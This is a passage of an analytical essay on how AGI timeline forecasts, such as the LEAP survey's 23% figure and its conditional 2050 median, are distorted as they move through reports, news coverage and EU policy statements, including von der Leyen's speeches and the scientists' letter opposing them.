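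Even Ana might not answer 23%. She believes the share will be either 0% or 100%, and that 0% is much more likely. If the institute asked for her best guess, she could sensibly write 0%. Which answer would score better depends on how the institute measures errors, and few people would work that out during a survey whose scenario descriptions alone run to more than two pages.

The panel's actual probability of rapid progress could therefore be higher or lower than 23%. It is probably lower if panel members expected some colleagues to misjudge progress. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 5% chance, but expects one in ten colleagues to be wrong whether or not it happens, should predict that 14% will say progress was rapid.

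But many people may have answered the question they expected, about how likely each scenario was. At least one superforecaster who took part later said he had done this. If most of the panel did the same, "a 23% chance" was close to what they meant, although the institute had asked something else. There is no way to tell how many people read the question each way.

Members of the research team defended the question. They said LEAP is supposed to produce forecasts that researchers can check later, and a vote of the panel gives a definite answer even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They also argued that asking people about their peers usefully separates a stubborn person's opinion from what the group will conclude. And they pointed out that this was one question among many, so the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings.

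The last point is fair. The report's broader claim, that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do, also rests on other forecasts, such as a median of only 2% growth in white-collar jobs between 2025 and the end of 2030. The need for a checkable question is a good reason to ask about the panel's vote, but not to leave out the direct question. The institute could have asked both, then scored the forecasts of the vote and reported the answer to the direct question as the probability.

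The argument about stubborn colleagues is weaker, because Ben has to guess what will happen with AI before he can guess how his peers will vote. His single percentage therefore combines his opinion of AI with his opinion of the panel.

By 2 December 2025, about three weeks after publication, the institute had changed the wording in both the report and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This is clumsier than "a 23% chance", but it matches the question. The institute had agreed with an earlier complaint that some of its summaries left out "most closely" and presented 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario itself.

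That omission mattered because panel members had to choose one of the three scenarios and couldn't answer "none of these". In the original report, the researchers also described the 28% for slow progress as the chance that AI would "plateau at close-to-current levels". But the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so the 28% isn't a forecast that progress will stop. Someone who expected no such robots would still have had to choose that scenario. People also disagreed widely about how big an advance it described. One critic thought it was close to AGI, while a member of the research team reported that some people thought AI had already reached the level in the scenario.

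### "AGI by 2050", if it comes before 2100

The LEAP median of 2050 for AGI answers the second half of a two-part question. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it did.

The heading over this result gives the date but omits the assumption: "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The paragraph below it correctly describes the date as conditional. But a reader who relies on the heading will think the experts give AGI even odds of arriving by 2050, when they give it lower odds.

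To remove the assumption, we can multiply each conditional chance by 80%:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the overall median in about 2057, roughly seven years later than the heading suggests.

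The effect is smaller for early dates. The same method moves the 25% date only from 2039 to about 2042. The assumption matters more for later dates because the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 makes up a growing share of the remaining probability. The overall chance reaches 75% only when the conditional chance reaches almost 94%, which is well after 2065.

Multiplying medians is a shortcut that can give the wrong answer. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, they give it a 50%, 20% and 80% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 76%, and the median of those is 30%.

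The shortcut would work perfectly if the experts who were most confident that AGI would arrive before 2100 also expected it soonest. That is plausible as a rough tendency, so the late 2050s is a reasonable estimate, though the institute could calculate a better one from the individual answers.

A reader also needs the definition of AGI that the panel used. The panel's question required performance at the level of a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article instead defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is a higher performance standard, but it has no cost limit. A writer who quoted the footnote's definition beside "2050" would be attaching the date to a question the panel hadn't answered.

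A heading can include a forecast's conditions. In its report on the tenth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute began a heading about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with "If AI progress is rapid", and the same heading also gives the forecast for slow progress. The eighth wave's heading could have been "If AGI comes before 2100, experts expect it by 2050".

### Who changed the question, and who corrected it

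| | AAAI's 76% | LEAP's 23% | LEAP's 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the question | Journalists, headline writers and an essayist | The survey's own researchers | The survey's own researchers, in a heading |
| Where readers could find the original | In full in Salvaggio's essay, and closely paraphrased in The Decoder's article | In an appendix, on page 104 | In the text under the heading |
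| Effect on how close AGI looks | Usually further away | Unclear | About seven years closer |
| Correction | None on Salvaggio's essay or The Decoder's article | Reworded within about three weeks | The heading still omits the condition |

Salvaggio's readers had the best chance of noticing the problem, because he gave them the question's original wording a few lines below the title. They needed no expertise to see that it was about scaling, not time. Readers of the LEAP report would have had to doubt a plain sentence in the summary, find the appendix and notice the difference between a share and a probability, which the researchers themselves had missed.

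A mistake in the original report also spreads in a way that a journalist's mistake doesn't. In November 2025, a reporter who wrote that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance was quoting the institute correctly, and would have found the same error when checking the summary. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that experts are putting "23% odds on rapid AI progress hitting by 2030".

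In *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*, Gizmodo relied on a looser comparison and took the report to mean that superintelligence would arrive much more slowly than companies had promised. The abstract encourages this reading by contrasting the panel's forecasts with company leaders' warnings of "imminent artificial superintelligence". Later in the report, the researchers acknowledge that they can't directly compare the leaders' claims with LEAP's questions.

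The institute deserves credit for changing its text in response to forum users, which few publishers in this field seem to have done. But an automatically generated summary in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, on the same page as the corrected sentence, still contains the claim that experts "assign only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress.

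## How the claims reach policy documents

Few officials read a survey of AI researchers from beginning to end. A forecast more often reaches them through a press release, a news report and a campaigner's briefing, and it can lose a different qualification at each step. Suppose the imaginary forecaster's table took this route:

| Text | What it tells readers | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | "12% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2035, for AI that can do most cognitive work" | |
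| Press release | "A 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2028" | The median and the definition |
| News headline | "AGI could arrive by 2028, says forecaster" | The probability |
| Campaign briefing | "Forecasters warn of AGI by 2028" | The fact that there was only one forecaster |
| Official text | "We expect AGI by 2028" | The source, and any sign of doubt |

A forecast can be distorted in this way without anyone lying. The press release and the headline are accurate, though the headline is selective. The briefing attributes the forecast to several forecasters instead of one, and the official text misstates it, because the forecaster thinks AGI probably won't arrive that soon. But someone who compared each text only with the one before it would see just a small change of wording.

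### Where exaggeration enters health news

Researchers have studied this process closely for health news, though apparently not for AGI forecasts. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal articles they described and the 668 news stories that followed.

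They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: firmer advice than the journal article gave, a claim of cause and effect where the article had only found a correlation, and a conclusion about people from research on animals or cells. Among the press releases where each kind was possible, 40% exaggerated the advice, 33% the causal claim and 36% the relevance to people. They measured exaggeration against the article, so any exaggeration in the article itself didn't count.

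Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, other releases | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, other releases |
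|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| From animals to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

Journalists mostly repeated exaggerations that universities had already made about cause and effect and about animal research. The result for advice didn't replicate. Bratton and colleagues suspect this was partly because their method could count a journalist's sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate as an exaggeration.

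These studies can't show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate the same findings. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomized trial with 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. They randomly assigned each release to receive suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a suggested sentence explaining whether the study could establish cause and effect, both, or neither. The press offices could refuse the suggestions.

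The suggested wording had a small effect. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to improve the press release's wording, and 52% when they hadn't. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%. The test was weak because many of the other press releases were already cautious and the press offices rejected 24 of the 59 rewordings of main claims.

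Adams and colleagues also grouped the press releases by their final content. When a release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, 20% of the news stories did too, compared with none when the release didn't. This comparison is no longer randomized, but it suggests that journalists usually drop such an explanation and hardly ever add one.

Caution didn't seem to reduce news coverage in the trial, though press officers may worry that it will. The news picked up 55% of press releases whether or not the researchers had tried to improve their wording. Sumner and colleagues had also found no clear advantage for exaggerated releases. However, Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

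Publicity about overstated claims may have helped reduce them. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases about correlations overstated cause and effect in 2014, compared with 13% in 2015, after an earlier study of the problem had attracted wide attention. The fall might have had other causes, and the smaller fall in news stories could have been due to chance.

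These percentages don't carry over directly to AGI forecasts, which often reach reporters through blogs and interviews, without a press officer. But "could" and "linked to" are similar qualifiers, and at least one AGI case fits the pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute itself turned a predicted 23% share of its panel into "a 23% chance" before any journalist repeated it.

### What a footnote is worth

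Policy reports, unlike newspapers, have footnotes, which make a figure look as though somebody has checked it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 statements in medical writing with their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong, which usually meant that the source didn't support the statement at all. The rate varied a lot from study to study.

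The same researchers' earlier review, Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%. The two reviews' rates are not directly comparable, because the newer review adjusted for studies that had counted references instead of individual statements. When Baethge and Jergas applied the same adjustment to the older set of studies, they got 17.0%. They found no sign that quotation accuracy had improved since the 1980s.

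Errors add up when writers copy from one another. If a figure passes through four documents, and each has an 8% chance of seriously misrepresenting the one before, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of them does. This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows the rate for policy reports. The errors also may not be independent, because careless writers may copy from other careless writers.

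Checks of this kind also miss selective quotation, because a paper that cites the AI Impacts survey's 2047 median but omits its 2116 median has still cited the survey correctly.

### "About 50 years away"

The claim that Metaculus forecasters used to think AGI was 50 years away has reached European policy advice. It comes from the 2020 median for the general question, which was about 2070. The 80,000 Hours review of expert forecasts then used that median as the starting point of a steep fall in the estimates.

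*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Negele, Juijn and colleagues, assesses whether the EU is ready for AGI. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published it in December 2025. Negele and colleagues call the 80,000 Hours review a useful starting point and repeat its Metaculus figures. According to those figures, forecasters put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, and by late 2024 gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031.

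Their version is better in some ways than the graph caption in the review. They correctly call the figure a median instead of a "mean", date the later forecast, and mention that the definition includes robotics. But they omit the review's warning that Metaculus users seem unusually interested in AI. They also call the definition "relatively demanding", although the review criticizes it as both too lax and too strict.

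The bigger problem is that the comparison ends in late 2024. Negele and colleagues searched for material between July and November 2025, and by the end of October the Metaculus median had moved to June 2033. They nevertheless present the late 2024 figures as part of a "pattern of shortening timelines", which was true of the period since 2020 but not of the previous year. Their footnote refers to Metaculus, where a reader in November 2026 would have found a median of 2030 and might have thought Negele and colleagues had miscopied the figure.

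In May 2026 the report came out again as a preprint, with the same text but no executive summary. By then the Metaculus figures were about a year and a half old.

### A range, and the window in the abstract

Negele and colleagues are also selective about the AI Impacts survey. They give the dates from the all-tasks question, a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by the 2040s, but not the all-occupations median of 2116. They do warn that the researchers' answers were "internally inconsistent", but not that the two medians are 69 years apart. They also say that the researchers had sharply brought forward many of their forecasts for particular tasks, but the average change was only one year.

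Negele and colleagues give figures for the groups that forecast earlier dates, but they describe the medians of the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament only as "substantially later".

A reader of the whole chapter learns that forecasts run from the next few years to late this century. Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and point out that company leaders have incentives to give early dates. They also report a 2023 review by Epoch AI, which combined two kinds of forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's.

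| Type of forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from explicit models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2080–2090 |
| Based on people's judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% | Mid-2040s |

Epoch AI's staff decided how much weight to give each forecast, so these percentages are partly their opinion. Negele and colleagues also state that the percentages predate the AI progress of 2024 and 2025.

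In the abstract, which is narrower than the chapter, Negele and colleagues call 2030 to 2040 "a plausible window" for the arrival of AGI, while allowing that it could come sooner and that much is uncertain. A busy official could easily take this to mean that AGI will probably arrive in the 2030s. But in Epoch AI's figures, the forecasts based on judgement put only 32 percentage points of probability between 2030 and 2050, and the models put 19, so the share for the 2030s alone must be smaller. The window makes sense as a period that governments should prepare for, which is how the chapter uses it, but the abstract would have been clearer if it had included a probability.

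This is still the fairest treatment of AGI dates among the European policy texts discussed here, because it includes both the early and the late forecasts.

### "We expect this to happen already next year"

The most prominent official statement about timing came from Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, on 20 May 2025. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025), she argued that the next EU budget should be more flexible. She complained that the current one had allocated 90% of the money in advance. As an example of how fast the world changes, she recalled that when officials negotiated it, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

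She didn't explain what approaching human reasoning would involve, how likely it was, or who had thought it would happen around 2050.

Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier, at a summit on AI in Paris. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." Several heads of AI companies did expect this. By May, "some expect" had become "we expect", which made other people's opinion sound like the Commission's own forecast. The wording changed between her own two speeches, without a journalist or campaigner relaying the claim.

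The contrast between 2050 and 2026 is also doubtful. The latest AI Impacts survey gave a median of 2047 for AI that can do every task, so "around 2050" wasn't an outdated view, although doing every task is a much higher bar than approaching human reasoning. If "2050" was a median and "next year" was the earliest date company leaders thought possible, she was comparing different points on different people's forecasts.

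A fuller account would have supported her argument better. The next EU budget covers 2028 to 2034, and the imaginary forecaster gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving before that period and a 43% chance during it. The EU could plan for human-level AI if it knew it was coming next year, but if it can't tell whether AGI will arrive before the budget ends, it has a good reason to keep some of the money uncommitted.

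### Where the date came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the answer took about three months. The Commission cited its own departments' professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people:

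- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has won the Turing Award
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia
- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI

As L'Indipendente points out, three of the four run companies that profit from high expectations of AI. Amodei said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". If the Commission had that remark in mind, it turned the earliest date he thought possible into the date it expected.

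The list may not show what the speechwriter used. The ICCL noticed that the Commission's answer contained a link associated with ChatGPT, and on 14 November 2025 it announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about undisclosed use of AI in official documents. The link could mean that an official looked for supporting sources only after the ICCL asked for them, or equally that somebody had used a chatbot to research the speech.

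### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. It had 73 signatories at first, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within a week. The signatories also wanted the Commission to examine AI companies' marketing claims properly and seek impartial scientific evidence.

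*AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces part of the letter, in which the signatories call the statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They say the Commission relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose claims they describe as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology".

The signatories don't mention Bengio there. If L'Indipendente's account of the Commission's answer is right, they quoted its list of sources selectively. The three names are accurate, but a reader who also saw a leading academic's name would be less sure that the Commission had listened only to people with something to sell. Bengio's presence on the list doesn't prove that he expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, and the signatories could have argued that, but leaving him out meant readers couldn't consider it.

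The signatories also contrast the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof". No forecast of AGI rests on formal proof, including those that put it many decades away, but the Commission should have looked for better evidence. Surveys of researchers were the obvious alternative, and the passage doesn't refer to any.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said its point was that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested, and that plans shouldn't depend on forecasts made five or ten years ago. The reply is consistent with the speech only if "approach" means something well short of "reach". It is much better than the sentence in the speech, but it came almost six months later, and RTÉ doesn't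 report a retraction.

### How "approach" became "reach"

People who objected to the statement, or reported the objections, often made it stronger than it was.

| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, budget speech | AI will "approach human reasoning" next year | |
| *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, a forum post | "expects human-level AI" | Approaching became arriving |
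| MLex | AI "would reach human-level reasoning by next year" | "Approach" became "reach" |
| TechCentral.ie | AI "will reach human-levels of reasoning in 2026" | The same, and "last week" for a speech from May |
| Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* | "a statement she recently made about AI superintelligence" | Human reasoning became superhuman |

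Von der Leyen did not mention superintelligence in her budget speech. The signatories used the word in their letter, but about the executives' claims, and Combs probably took it from there for his article in The National. He quotes her actual words further down, so a careful reader could spot the difference. The forum post quotes the passage in full, and a commenter suggests reading the remark as a general shift towards earlier dates instead of a prediction.

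These changes make von der Leyen seem to expect AGI sooner, but they probably make readers think it is further away. A prediction of superintelligence by 2026 is much easier to ridicule than a prediction that AI will approach human reasoning, which helps anyone who wants to dismiss early dates. There is no reason to think the writers intended this. Most were summarizing a dispute in a few lines, and "reach" is shorter than "approach" and seems to mean almost the same thing.

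Negele and colleagues quote the statement word for word in the introduction to their December report, as a sign that the assumption that AGI may arrive soon is taking hold "across governments, industry and the expert community". This is a fair description of what politicians were saying, and the report's chapter on timing doesn't use her statement as evidence. But according to the Commission, her view came largely from industry, so a reader who treats governments and industry as independent sources is partly counting the same executives' views twice.

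The report's main recommendation is that the President of the Commission should order a study of how Europe can prepare for AGI. The introduction includes her own statement as part of the case for the study.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

A written policy has more authority than a line in a speech. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan (in German, *Aktionsplan für den KI-Kontinent*) is a formal communication, dated 9 April 2025, to the European Parliament and the EU's member governments.

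*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the Commission as writing that the next generation of frontier models should "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the ICCL who signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, object to this sentence as speculation built into policy.

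The sentence gives no year or probability. "The next generation" suggests that something will happen soon, since companies were releasing new models every few months. But "towards" commits the Commission to very little, because almost any improvement would be a step towards AGI. An official could therefore defend the sentence whatever happened, even though a reader could take it to mean that AGI was one model away.

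The critics Shrishak and Birhane report that the Commission expected the leap. Negele and colleagues, describing the same sentence, write that the next models "could amount to" one, which turns an expectation into a possibility. The critics' version is closer to the original, but their quotation stops before the definition of AGI as AI that can handle complex and varied tasks and match human capabilities. Negele and colleagues include that definition.

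Shrishak and Birhane also criticize Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital affairs, for declaring in a speech that machines now surpass humans in intelligence "for the first time". They complain that he offered no evidence. He gave no date for AGI, but a listener could reasonably conclude that it had already arrived.

### Did any decision depend on a date?

In none of these cases is there evidence that officials would have decided differently if they had used another forecast.

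Von der Leyen's budget speech doesn't tie any spending to AI reaching a particular level by 2026. Her case for flexibility also relied on storms, floods and other unpredictable emergencies, and it would have been almost as strong without the sentence about human reasoning.

In the Paris speech, she announced €50 billion to add to €150 billion pledged by businesses and investors, with the aim of raising €200 billion for AI in Europe. Her remark about models approaching human reasoning came in the opening paragraph, long before the announcement. She justified the investment by citing competitiveness, access to computing power and the use of AI in industry, all of which would matter even if AGI were 50 years away.

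Shrishak told RTÉ that by promoting hype, the Commission "risks proposing harmful policies, wasting public funds". As examples of the cost, he and Birhane cite the Commission's own text-generating tool, GPT@EC, which will cost about €7 million over three years, and the cloud services it runs on, for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft almost €200 million between 2020 and 2024. But those payments came before either speech, and whether officials need a writing tool doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

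The EU's goal of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years is a better example. Someone who expected AGI very soon would be more willing to accept the electricity use. Shrishak and Birhane illustrate the scale of that use with Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. But they don't show that anyone set the target because they expected AGI soon, and ordinary demand for computing would also be a reason to build.

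Negele and colleagues are the most open about how their advice depends on timing. They write that governments should adjust their investments and institutions if roughly human-level AI can plausibly emerge within two decades, and that the right response would be different if it came much later or never. That threshold is low enough that their advice stays the same whether the Metaculus median is 2031 or 2033, and a study costs little compared with the harm of being unprepared. The same dates would need closer scrutiny if they were used to justify spending hundreds of billions.

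A forecast might still affect decisions without being cited. A minister who keeps hearing that human-level AI is a year away may give it more attention and more money. Showing that this happened would require drafts, minutes or the recollections of the people involved. The ICCL's request produced a list of sources for one sentence, which is more than the public usually gets, but the list doesn't show what anyone did because of that sentence.

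The Commission's clarification has spread less widely than the statement. A copy of the budget speech on a business association's website reproduces the original sentence without a note, as is normal for a transcript. The National updated its article three days after publication but kept "superintelligence" in the headline. Negele and colleagues' report appeared about a month after the Commission replied, and the May 2026 version still quotes von der Leyen without mentioning the reply.
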